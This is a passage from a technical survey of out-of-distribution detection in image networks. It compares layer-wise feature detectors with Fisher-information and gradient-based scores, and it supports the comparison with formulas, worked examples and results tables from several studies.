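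With ImageNet as P, the best layer depended on the out-distribution. Textures and ImageNet-C (ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and similar damage) were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO (hand-checked photographs of new classes) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes) were easiest to detect in the last layer. In a two-dimensional plot of the codes, the damaged images formed clusters by type of damage at layers 4 and 7 but largely overlapped with normal images in the last layer.

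ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R both keep the familiar classes and change their appearance, but ImageNet-C stands out in early layers and ImageNet-R in late ones. The results therefore do not divide neatly into covariate shift in early layers and semantic shift in late ones. Blur, as in ImageNet-C, changes fine detail everywhere in a picture. A sculpture of a dog, as in ImageNet-R, has ordinary edges and surfaces but an unusual combination of them, which may be why it stands out only in later layers.

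Using several layers instead of only the last raised the AUROC on every out-distribution. For the transformer, the full method averaged 0.924 over eight sets of new classes, and the best of seven other detectors averaged 0.894. Nearly all of this gain came from textures, digits, clothing and X-rays. On the four sets of ordinary photographs, the best other detector was about as good or slightly better. On ResNet-50, the full method led by only 0.003 on average, and on SSB-Hard it scored 0.643, compared with 0.725 for the best other detector.

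The researchers also had a vision-language model describe each feature in words and judge whether the most active features fitted a given image. The features fitted familiar images better than foreign or altered ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. Mismatches are easier to find among late features, because a description such as "spiders on a web" fits fewer pictures than one such as "yellow and orange colors". This may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that damaged images stand out in early layers. Karmacharya and colleagues also warn that a mismatch in a late layer may result from a change that began in an earlier one.

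### One layer or a combination?

Meza De la Jara and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about single intermediate layers. They tested seven types of pretrained network, including CLIP, DINOv2 and transformers trained on class labels, with ImageNet as P. For networks with a classifier, they passed each layer's features directly to the classifier's final stage and used the resulting confidence. For CLIP, they compared each layer's features with captions such as "a photo of a dog", using the conversion that CLIP normally applies to its last layer. If $I_\ell(x)$ is the converted image feature and $T_k$ the caption feature for class $k$, the confidence at layer $\ell$ is

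$$C_\ell(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{\cos(I_\ell(x),\,T_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(I_\ell(x),\,T_k)/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the confidence.

The last layer was the best single layer for most networks, and in the few exceptions another layer was only slightly better. Averaging the confidence over a selected group of layers, always including the last, helped some networks a lot. The table gives the FPR95 for two versions of CLIP, one that divides images into 16-pixel patches and one that uses 32-pixel patches.

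| Out-distribution | 16-pixel patches, last layer | 16-pixel patches, selected layers | 32-pixel patches, last layer | 32-pixel patches, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 12.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.4% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Places | 43.7% | 35.7% | 46.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% | 60.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 29.0% |

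With 16-pixel patches, the same selection that more than halved the errors on textures made detection of SUN scenes worse. A larger CLIP network improved only from 37.2% to 37.1% on average, and transformers trained on class labels hardly changed.

A layer that is poor by itself can improve a combination if its errors are independent of the other layers' errors. Suppose the confidences at two layers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and familiar images average 1 point higher than foreign ones at both layers. Each layer then has an AUROC of 0.76. If their errors are independent, averaging the two layers keeps the gap at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, which raises the AUROC to 0.84. If the second layer instead has no gap, the average has a gap of only 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.69, which is worse than the first layer alone.

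Meza De la Jara and colleagues offer a proof that averaging also makes the gap larger than at the best single layer, but this cannot be right, because an average of several gaps is never larger than the largest of them. The benefit of averaging must come from reduced noise, which requires informative layers that make different errors. This fits their finding that groups of three to six layers worked best and that adding more layers often hurt performance.

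The best groups also varied with the in-distribution. When the researchers ranked all groups for ImageNet and for Pascal-VOC, a smaller collection of everyday objects, the two top-50 lists shared only four groups. However, using the same group for both datasets may worsen detection only slightly. The four shared groups had an average FPR95 of 30.0% across the two datasets, compared with 28.8% for groups chosen separately for each dataset.

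### What each study measures at a layer

Karmacharya and colleagues found that some out-distributions are easiest to detect in early layers, but Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the last layer is usually best. Much of this disagreement probably arises because the two studies compare features with different things. Karmacharya and colleagues fit a new autoencoder to each layer, so they compare an input with training images at that layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues reuse a final stage that was fitted only to the last layer during training.

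If an early layer responds strongly to fine noise added to a photograph of a dog, the photograph's code at that layer will differ from the average code for dogs, and the autoencoder method can detect the photograph. The reused final stage depends on features that already separate dogs from cats. Given early features, it assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes whether or not the photograph contains noise, so its confidence is almost the same in both cases. Meza De la Jara and colleagues observed nearly uniform predictions in the early layers of networks trained on class labels.

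A low AUROC in their experiment therefore means only that the final stage cannot extract the relevant information from a layer, which may still contain it. Reusing the final stage is somewhat reasonable when a network has residual connections, because they let successive layers share the same coordinates. In convolutional networks the layers differ in size, so the researchers had to insert a random conversion before the final stage, which makes low results in early layers even harder to interpret. They also averaged their single-layer results over four out-distributions, which could hide an early layer that detects only one of them well.

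An experiment with chest X-rays supports this explanation. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) computed separate class averages and covariances at every stage of a network that detects fluid around the lungs. The training scans showed no medical devices, and Q consisted of scans with pacemakers. The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer and 0.751 at the best earlier stage. In a second test, the network was trained only on scans of men and Q consisted of scans of women. The figures were then 0.556 and 0.722.

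These gains are upper limits, because picking the best stage requires the test outliers. But an equally weighted sum of the distances from several stages, excluding the last hidden layer, still gave 0.714 and 0.703. Including the last hidden layer lowered both figures to about 0.64.

Even with the reused final stage, the last layer does not always perform best. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, applied the same kind of measurement to UniMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Early layers gave the best average AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD data for MIDOG, a set of microscope images of tumor tissue, while middle layers were best for brain scans. They attribute the MIDOG result to the importance of fine texture in tissue images. The last layer was also a weak baseline, with an AUROC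 of only 0.505 on the near-OOD tissue images and 0.086 on the far-OOD data for brain scans.

What each study compares is therefore only part of the explanation, because the images also matter. A direct test would apply both measurements to the same layers of one network and report results for each out-distribution separately. Both measurements are based on a layer's features, and statistics based on gradients with respect to the layer's weights could give different results.

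### Choosing layers without outliers

Someone with only samples from P can measure how a layer behaves on those samples, but not how well it separates them from unknown images. Any rule for choosing layers must therefore assume that the two are related.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues assume that a good group of layers gives familiar images similar confidences. For each group, they sort the confidences of in-distribution images into the bins of a histogram. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, they choose the group with the lowest entropy:

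$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

The entropy is low if most images fall into a few bins. In the experiments, groups with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95. But the assumption can fail, because a group of layers that gives every image the same confidence, familiar or not, has zero entropy and detects nothing. Randomly chosen groups performed about as well on average, although their results varied widely. Choosing a group for its low entropy may therefore mainly help a builder avoid a bad one.

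Rai and colleagues found two problems with the rule on medical images. On brain scans, changing the number of bins lowered the AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points. On the tissue images, the layers the rule selected raised the AUROC on far-OOD data from 0.843 to 0.971 but lowered it on near-OOD data from 0.505 to 0.291. The near-OOD images came from other cancers, species and laboratories, which are probably the changes a hospital would encounter most often.

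To fix this, they averaged the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. This raised the near-OOD AUROC to 0.546 and kept the far-OOD AUROC at 0.974. With a second medical network, BioMedCLIP, the near-OOD AUROC was only 0.364, below the 0.527 of the last layer alone. Estimating the entropy more stably cannot help if low entropy is the wrong criterion for the out-distribution being tested.

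Weighting all layers equally avoids having to select among them, but it assumes that each layer is equally relevant. It often works well. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) compares an input with class averages at several stages of a convolutional network and weights the stages equally. On CIFAR-10, the method's average AUROC over five out-distributions was 0.950 for one network, compared with 0.927 for the best competitor. Karmacharya and colleagues also settled on equal weights. Other weights improved detection of particular kinds of shift, but choosing them would have required prior knowledge or samples from the test distribution.

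### Choosing layers with outliers

Example outliers remove the need to guess which layers matter, but they tie the choice of layers to one out-distribution. Anthony and Kamnitsas added either a gray square or a white ring to chest X-rays and found that the two marks were easiest to detect at different depths. When they fitted layer weights to one mark, detection of the other became worse.

Artificial outliers have the same limitation. Gul and colleagues describe an earlier method that cuts training images into pieces, rearranges them, and selects the part of the network that best separates these scrambled images from intact ones. The scrambled images serve as a proxy out-distribution with familiar textures but no overall arrangement. A layer chosen this way may not detect blur well, because blur leaves the arrangement intact.

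In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) take a more flexible approach, training a small network called a router to choose CLIP layers separately for each test image. The router picks up to nine layers, always including the last, and the OOD score uses only the confidence at those layers. As outliers, they use 5,078 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, found by searching for words at least two steps away from any ImageNet class in a dictionary of related meanings.

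The average FPR95 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures was 45.6% for the last layer alone and 34.6% for the single group that worked best on the web pictures. The router reduced it to 18.9% using the same pictures and candidate groups, so most of the improvement came from choosing a group for each image. A hypothetical selector that knows which test images are foreign would reach 7.1%. That figure overstates how much further the error could fall, because knowing the answer would help the selector even if the layers differed only by chance.

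The result still depends on the outliers used for training. De la Jara and colleagues kept the router and the number of outliers the same and changed only their source:

| Source of the training outliers | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Web pictures | 18.9% |
| Best alternative dataset | 23.7% |
| Crops from familiar images | 26.7% |
| Generic synthetic images | 27.4% |

A builder can also keep separate detectors at several depths and reject an input if any of them flags it. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided their network into four parts and tested this on scans with pacemakers and scans of women together. The shares of familiar and foreign scans classified correctly averaged 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single detector with fitted layer weights.

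Each additional detector adds false alarms. If four independent detectors each reject 5% of familiar inputs, together they reject 18.5%. To keep the total at 5%, each may reject only about 1.3%, which makes it less sensitive to the changes it detects best. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose their four thresholds using the pacemaker scans and the scans of women, so even here the out-distributions determined how much weight each depth received.

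## How does Fisher information score an input layer by layer?

A detector can use a layer's weights as well as its features. If a generative model were trained on one new image, each weight would change slightly, and the size of the changes indicates how badly the current weights suit that image. Dauncey and colleagues used this idea to build a detector that takes one measurement per layer. To judge which changes are large, they start from Fisher information, which describes how much a model's distribution changes when each parameter changes.

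### The log-likelihood gradient

For a model with parameters $\theta$, the log-likelihood gradient of an input $x$ is

$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)$$

It has one entry per parameter. A positive entry means that a small increase in that parameter would make the input more likely. Over the model's own samples, the gradient averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[g(x)] = \int p(x;\theta)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p(x;\theta)}{p(x;\theta)}\,dx = \nabla_\theta \int p(x;\theta)\,dx = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

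It also averages to zero over the training data once training reaches an optimum, because otherwise a small change in the parameters could raise the average log-likelihood. The gradients for individual images still point in various directions, but they cancel in the average.

For images from another distribution Q, the gradients need not cancel. *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* interprets the gradient that remains as structure that the model has not learned but could learn. For example, a driver learns little from a cloud with an unfamiliar shape, since the next cloud will look different again, but can learn from seeing a skateboarder for the first time what skateboarders look like and how they move.

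This interpretation applies to averages over many inputs. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of $n$ independent inputs from Q, its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}_Q[g] \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}_Q(g)$$

The first term measures the learnable structure. The second comes from differences between individual inputs and shrinks as the batch grows. The second term is largest for a single image, so a large gradient may mean only that the image is noisy.

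### Why the raw length misleads

The length of a gradient depends on how the programmer writes the model. The same blog post gives the example of storing a parameter at a tenth of its value and multiplying it by 10 whenever the model uses it. The model's distribution stays the same, but the gradient for that parameter becomes ten times as large.

The Fisher information matrix corrects for this. It is the average outer product of the gradient with itself over the model's own samples:

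$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[g(x)\,g(x)^\top\big]$$

If someone changes the parameters by a small amount $\delta$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$. A large diagonal entry therefore belongs to a parameter to which the model is sensitive. Dividing by $F$ gives the statistic

$$T(x) = g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x)$$

In the example, the gradient grows by a factor of 10 and the matching diagonal entry of $F$ grows by a factor of 100, so $T$ is unchanged. $T$ also stays the same under any other smooth, invertible change of parameters.

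Statisticians call $g$ the score and the resulting test Rao's score test, which Rao published in 1948. For $n$ inputs with average score $\bar g$, the statistic is $n\,\bar g^\top F^{-1}\bar g$. If the inputs come from the model and $n$ is large, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of $k$ squared independent standard normal variables, where $k$ is the number of parameters and also the distribution's mean.

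### One input to a normal distribution

Let the model be $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ with parameters $\mu$ and $\log\sigma$, and let $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ be the input's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\log\sigma - \tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 z^2$$

Its derivative is $z/\sigma$ with respect to $\mu$ and $z^2-1$ with respect to $\log\sigma$. Under the model, the averages of their squares are $1/\sigma^2$ and 2, and the average of their product is zero. $F$ is therefore diagonal, and the statistic has two separate parts:

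$$T(x) = z^2 + \frac{(z^2-1)^2}{2}$$

| $z$ | $\mu$ part | $\log\sigma$ part | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 32 | 41 |

An input exactly at the mean would be more likely under a smaller $\sigma$, and one at $z = 3$ would be more likely under a larger $\sigma$ and a different $\mu$. The score has one part for $\mu$ and one for $\sigma$, and each averages 1 under the model. A chi-square variable with $k = 2$ exceeds 5.99 with a probability of 5%. The score of a single input follows this distribution only approximately, so a detector with this threshold would reject 6.9% of normal inputs.

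The sum simplifies to $T = (z^4+1)/2$, which grows with distance from the mean. For a single input and a normal P, the full score test therefore ranks inputs exactly as the low-density rule does. Both have an AUROC of 0.06 when P is $N(0,1)$ and the out-of-distribution inputs come from $N(0,0.1^2)$.

Using more inputs or keeping the two parts separate can recover the lost information. A batch of 20 inputs from $N(0,0.1^2)$ has a statistic of about 9.8, well above 5.99, because a smaller $\sigma$ would make every input more likely. The $\log\sigma$ part alone has an AUROC of 0.78 against $N(0,0.1^2)$, even with single inputs.

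### The out-distribution behind the score test

The score test also has an implied alternative. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, state it as the hypothesis that the new inputs come from the same family of models with different parameters. For a small change $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio is approximately

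$$\log\frac{p(x;\theta+\delta)}{p(x;\theta)} \approx \delta^\top g(x) - \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

if one replaces the input's own second derivatives by their average. The change that favors the input most is $\delta = F^{-1}g(x)$, and it gives a log-likelihood ratio of $\tfrac12\,T(x)$. The score test thus compares the trained model with whichever nearby model suits the input best.

For some out-distributions, no nearby model fits better. If Q produces only $-1$ and 1, with equal probability, it has the same mean and variance as $N(0,1)$. Both gradients then average to zero, and testing more inputs would not raise the statistic. A network with millions of parameters can express far more changes than a normal distribution can, but a model that produces house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 photographs is probably not a small change away from Glow's trained parameters. The theory behind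 the test therefore does not guarantee success on SVHN.

The score test needs only the gradient at the model's existing parameters, whereas direct alternatives would fit new parameters to every test input. Bergamin and colleagues tried two classical tests of the latter kind, using a few training steps per input, but the updates were too unstable.

### Changing the input's coordinates

A density changes when someone describes the same inputs in different coordinates, such as HSV colors instead of RGB, but the log-likelihood gradient does not. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the change-of-variables formula gives

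$$\log p_{\text{new}}(f(x);\theta) = \log p(x;\theta) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term depends on the image but not on the model's parameters. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{new}}(f(x);\theta) = \nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)$$

$F$ does not change either, because it is an average of products of these gradients. Dauncey and colleagues prove this and conclude that their layer-wise measurements satisfy Le Lan and Dinh's principle that a change of coordinates should not alter which inputs a detector rejects. The typicality test does not satisfy this principle.

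The proof concerns a single trained model described in two ways. A new network trained on the same images converted to HSV will probably learn different parameters, because a convolution over hue values computes something different from one over red values. With limited data, the choice of color format can therefore still affect the gradients.

### From one huge matrix to one number per layer

The exact statistic is impractical to compute for a deep model. For a model with 44 million parameters, $F$ has about $1.9\times10^{15}$ entries, and storing them at four bytes each takes about 7,700 terabytes. Inverting $F$ also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Bergamin and colleagues add that the inverse may not exist, because different parameter values in a deep network can produce the same distribution.

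Dauncey and colleagues ignore the entries that link parameters in different layers and replace the block for each layer $\ell$ by a multiple $c_\ell$ of the identity matrix. If $g_\ell$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$, the statistic becomes

$$T(x) \approx \sum_\ell \frac{\lVert g_\ell(x)\rVert^2}{c_\ell}$$

The only quantities left to compute are the layer-wise gradient norms $\lVert g_\ell(x)\rVert^2$.

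The evidence for the approximation comes from computed parts of $F$, where the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the off-diagonal ones. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a matrix has far more entries off the diagonal than on it. In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 parameters, with 5 in every diagonal entry and 1 everywhere else, the model's sensitivity is 1,004 when all the parameters change by the same amount and 4 in every direction perpendicular to that. Two gradients of length 1 in these directions should contribute about 0.001 and 0.25 to the statistic, a 250-fold difference, but the approximation treats them alike.

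The approximation also brings back part of the rescaling problem. Rescaling a whole layer only changes $c_\ell$, which a detector can estimate, but rescaling a single weight within the layer changes the norm in a way that a single factor for the layer can't correct.

A cruder approximation of curvature can work better in practice. Zhdanov et al. (2025), in *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the Fisher matrix with the identity matrix in a related method for classifiers, and detection improved in experiments with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They attribute the gain to poor alignment between the Fisher matrix and typical features. Because the experiments used classifiers, they only indirectly support making the same change in a generative model.

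### The detector step by step

Dauncey and colleagues do not need to know the constants $c_\ell$. The method works as follows:

1. Take a trained generative model and a set of in-distribution images that it did not see in training.
2. For each image, compute the log-likelihood gradient by backpropagation, the procedure that training itself uses. Split the gradient by layer and compute the squared length of each part.
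3. Take the logarithm of each squared length. Dividing by $c_\ell$ now only subtracts a constant.
4. For each layer, fit a normal distribution to these logarithms, with mean $m_\ell$ and standard deviation $s_\ell$.
5. For a new image, compute the same logarithms and add up their negative log-densities over the layers.

Apart from a constant, the OOD score is

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\log\lVert g_\ell(x)\rVert^2 - m_\ell}{s_\ell}\right)^2$$

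Here is an invented example with three layers:

| Layer | Held-out mean | Held-out standard deviation | New image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The new image has an OOD score of 5.0, compared with an average of 1.5 for images from P. Most of the new image's score comes from the third layer, where its gradient is unusually short. The length of the whole gradient would barely show this, because most of that length comes from the second layer. The squared length of the whole gradient is about 162 for the new image and about 159 for an image with the average value at every layer.

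Because the detector measures the spread $s_\ell$ on held-out images, it also depends less on the chi-square law. If $F$ were a multiple of the identity and the gradients were normally distributed, the squared norm for a layer with 10,000 parameters would vary by only about 1.4% from image to image. A detector that used this figure could raise many false alarms if the true spread were larger.

Summing over the layers treats their norms as independent. Dauncey and colleagues found only weak correlations between the norms, which supports this treatment and suggests that each layer contributes its own information. The method has no settings to tune and needs no example outliers.

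The method has an implied out-distribution. Its last step rejects an input when the density of its log gradient norms, rather than of the image itself, is low. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the best test against a Q that spreads its inputs evenly over all combinations of log gradient norms and otherwise matches P. As with density on images, the ranking can depend on the choice of coordinates. Taking logarithms is reasonable, but a normal distribution fitted to the norms themselves could rank the same images differently.

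### What the experiments found

Dauncey and colleagues compared their detector, which uses layer-wise gradient norms, with the typicality test. They ran the comparison on pairs of image datasets with several types of generative model, including Glow and diffusion models, using both single images and batches of five. Their detector did better for most combinations of model and datasets, but some of its failures were severe.

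One Glow model was trained on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with 32-by-32-pixel images. With the same formula for both out-distributions, its AUROC was a nearly perfect 0.9967 against GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, but 0.2997 against the celebrity faces of CelebA, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An AUROC of 0.2997 means that a random face usually had more ordinary gradient norms than a random ImageNet image. ImageNet images vary widely, so their gradient norms probably do too, and a uniform set of portraits could fall near the middle of the range at most layers. If this is the reason, more training images would not help.

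For the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, gradient norms detected SVHN's images of house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.5574, while the typicality test reached 0.9007. The images had unusual likelihoods under this model, but their gradients were hardly unusual. Gradient norms beat the typicality test more often than they lose to it, but using them instead of the test here would have meant losing a good detector of house numbers.

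### Combining gradients with likelihood

The two tests fail on different out-distributions, so a detector could use both, as Bergamin and colleagues proposed in 2022. They compute one gradient statistic for the whole network and replace $F$ with either the identity matrix or a diagonal matrix estimated from the training data. They rejected estimating the diagonal matrix from the model's own samples because some of their models generate images one pixel value at a time, which makes sampling slow.

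They explain why the tests complement each other using the model $N(\theta, I)$, in which only the mean $\theta$ can change. The in-distribution is $N(0,I)$ in $D$ dimensions. For $n$ inputs, the score test depends on the length of their sum, and the typicality test depends on how far the average of $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ is from $D/2$.

Two cases with $D = 3{,}072$ show how the score statistic differs from the typicality test. A single input of all zeros has a score statistic of 0, the least suspicious value possible, but the typicality test rejects it because $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ is 1,536 below its average, or about 39 standard deviations. For five identical copies of an ordinary input, the score statistic is five times its expected value, but the typicality test does not reject them.

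To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues convert each result into a p-value, the share of held-out in-distribution inputs with a larger statistic. Fisher's method then combines $k$ p-values into

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j$$

If the tests are independent and the input comes from P, $X^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. For example, p-values of 0.5 and 0.001 give $X^2 = 15.2$ and a combined p-value of 0.004. The weak result of the first test makes the combined p-value higher than 0.001, but it is still low.

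Bergamin and colleagues report that the combination was more accurate overall, but they acknowledge that its power still depends on the out-distribution, citing the impossibility proof of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. For example, when Dauncey and colleagues used Fisher's method with the ImageNet32 Glow, the AUROC against traffic signs fell from 0.9967 to 0.4482. Fisher's method treats every p-value the same way, so adding a misleading test can make a good detector much worse.

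Dauncey and colleagues also discuss ROSE, an earlier gradient-based detector for generative models by Choi and colleagues. The method Dauncey and colleagues propose differs from the single statistic of Bergamin and colleagues mainly by keeping the layers separate until the last step.

### Fisher information in classifiers

A classifier models the label $y$ given the image $x$, not the image itself. The true label of a test image is unknown, so detectors average over the labels that the classifier considers possible. This gives each image its own Fisher matrix:

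$$F_x = \sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid x)^\top$$

The Fisher information for a single image describes how strongly the network's prediction for that image reacts to changes in the weights. The matrix $F$ of a generative model describes the model's whole distribution, so the two kinds of detector measure different things even when both papers use the term Fisher information.

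Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, compare the matrix of a new input with the average matrix $F_D$ of the $M$ training inputs. Their method, SCOD, treats the trained weights as the center of a normal distribution over plausible weights. Training inputs narrow this distribution along directions that affect their predictions and leave the other directions wide. The OOD score is the expected change in the prediction if someone drew new weights from the distribution:

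$$S(x) = \operatorname{Tr}\Big(F_x\,\big(M F_D + \varepsilon^{-2} I\big)^{-1}\Big)$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ sets how far weights may vary along directions that the training data do not constrain. The formula equals the average of $g^\top A\,g$ over the possible labels, where $A$ is the inverse matrix in the formula. SCOD is therefore close to a score test averaged over labels.

SCOD avoids the identity approximation by relying on earlier findings that only a few directions in weight space have large Fisher information. It passes over the training data once, compresses each input's Fisher matrix with random projections, and recovers the leading directions from the result. Unlike a layer-wise approximation, this keeps the links between layers. Leaving out the remaining directions can only raise the OOD score, so any error from doing so makes the detector more cautious. Sharma and colleagues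 report detection comparable to or better than that of existing methods, with less computation.

Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, avoid computing the large matrix $F_x$ by measuring the Fisher information along a single direction. They choose the direction $v$ in which a small change to the weights lowers the entropy of the prediction fastest, and compute $v^\top F_x v$. A large value means making the classifier more certain would change its prediction a lot.

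In one test, inverting the green color channel in images of landscapes and street scenes reduced a classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 30%. Fisher information detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the entropy of the prediction. An ensemble of five separately trained networks also reached 0.76, but took five times as much training.

A second experiment removed images of dogs with dark backgrounds from the training data of a cat-and-dog classifier. The trained classifier labeled 99% of such dogs as cats. Entropy, even with an ensemble, had an AUROC below 0.5 for detecting them, while the Fisher measure stayed well above 0.5 for much of the training but also dropped after about 15 rounds. By round 20 the classifier was on average about 99% confident on the dark images. Because $F_x$ shrinks toward zero as one class probability approaches 1, the measure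 loses its signal on confident mistakes, which are the most important ones to detect.

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, use Fisher information without any gradients of the weights. They measure the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions when Fisher information defines the length of each small step. For two predictions $p$ and $p'$, it is

$$d(p,p') = 2\arccos\sum_y \sqrt{p_y\,p'_y}$$

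Predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.93 apart, and two fully confident predictions of different classes are at the maximum distance of $\pi$. The OOD score adds up the distances from an input's prediction to a typical prediction for each class. When the whole network is accessible, another version of the score also uses distances between features at each layer.

Gomes and colleagues compared this version with an earlier Mahalanobis detector by measuring the share of out-distribution inputs each rejects when 95% of normal inputs pass. The improvement was 11.2% with tuning on out-distribution data and 2.5% with tuning on adversarial examples, so most of the advantage depended on having suitable outliers to tune on.

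### Do gradients add anything?

The main objection to gradient-based detectors is that a simpler calculation gives the same information. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) make this case for classifiers, starting from the last layer.

Suppose that the last layer multiplies the features $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ a vector with 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product of $e_y - p$ and $h$, so its squared length is $\lVert e_y - p\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2$. Averaging over the labels gives the trace of the last layer's Fisher matrix:

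$$\operatorname{Tr}(F_{x,W}) = \lVert h\rVert^2\,\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The first factor is the size of the features and the second is the uncertainty of the prediction. A detector can compute both from a forward pass, without a gradient.

The objection was mainly to GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021). GradNorm measures how strongly the weights would have to change to make the prediction uniform. Familiar images tend to get confident predictions, which are far from uniform, so their gradients are usually longer. Dauncey and colleagues expect the log-likelihood gradient to be shorter for familiar images. For the last layer, GradNorm reduces to the product of feature size and a measure of confidence.

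Igoe and colleagues compared gradient-based OOD scores with simple functions of the prediction. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six ways of choosing P and Q from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

| OOD score | All layers | Last layer | No gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the prediction from uniform | | | 0.935 |
| Uncertainty, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | | | 0.933 |
| Expected gradient length | 0.926 | 0.925 | |
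| Expected squared gradient length (Fisher trace) | 0.921 | 0.919 | |
| GradNorm | 0.892 | 0.906 | |

The two simple measures performed best, and gradients from all layers were either barely better or worse than those from the last layer. But the differences between the best measures are small compared with the variation between dataset pairs (standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09). With CIFAR-10 as P and SVHN as Q, GradNorm reached 0.995, while the distance from uniform reached only 0.948.

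On ImageNet, feature size mattered more. The energy measure had an average AUROC of 0.827 alone and 0.879 when multiplied by feature size, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm. The expected gradient length fell to 0.694. Igoe and colleagues are unsure why. Familiar images tend to have larger features, which lengthen the gradient, and more certain predictions, which shorten it, and these opposing effects may be part of the reason.

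These results show convincingly that a single gradient norm adds little in a classifier, but they are weaker evidence about the detector of Dauncey and colleagues. The exact formula covers only the last layer, and the "all layers" versions merge the whole network into one number, so a short gradient at one layer and a long one at another can cancel, as in the three-layer example. Igoe and colleagues also did not test generative models, which have no class probabilities that could serve as a shortcut. For those models, the natural gradient-free alternative is the likelihood. The typicality test based on it does worse than the gradient-based detector on most dataset pairs but clearly better on some.

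At a fully connected layer, the weight gradient for one input is the outer product of the layer's input features and an error signal from the layers above. The gradient's norm is therefore the product of their norms, and only the error signal requires backpropagation. A fair test would compare gradient norms at every layer with equally detailed statistics of the features at the same layers.

### A Fisher detector from 2026

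In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) accept the link to feature size and uncertainty and use it to build a better detector. They start from the trace of the Fisher matrix, which they find tends to be higher for out-distribution inputs. They then replace the product with a sum, because one weak factor in a product can suppress a strong one.

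An online summary of the paper, PaperNotes' *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, describes three terms in the sum. They are the uncertainty of the prediction, the size of the features along directions that separate the known classes, and the size of the remaining part. The weights give each term the same variance on in-distribution data, so choosing them requires no outliers. The summary gives these AUROCs for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet:

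| Detector | ImageNet-O (other classes) | iNaturalist | Places365 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (product) | 0.890 | 0.969 | 0.863 | 0.886 |
| Fisher-based sum | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.895 | 0.934 |
| Energy | 0.917 | 0.979 | 0.891 | 0.906 |
| IGEOOD | 0.917 | 0.979 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| ViM | 0.923 | 0.989 | 0.908 | 0.933 |

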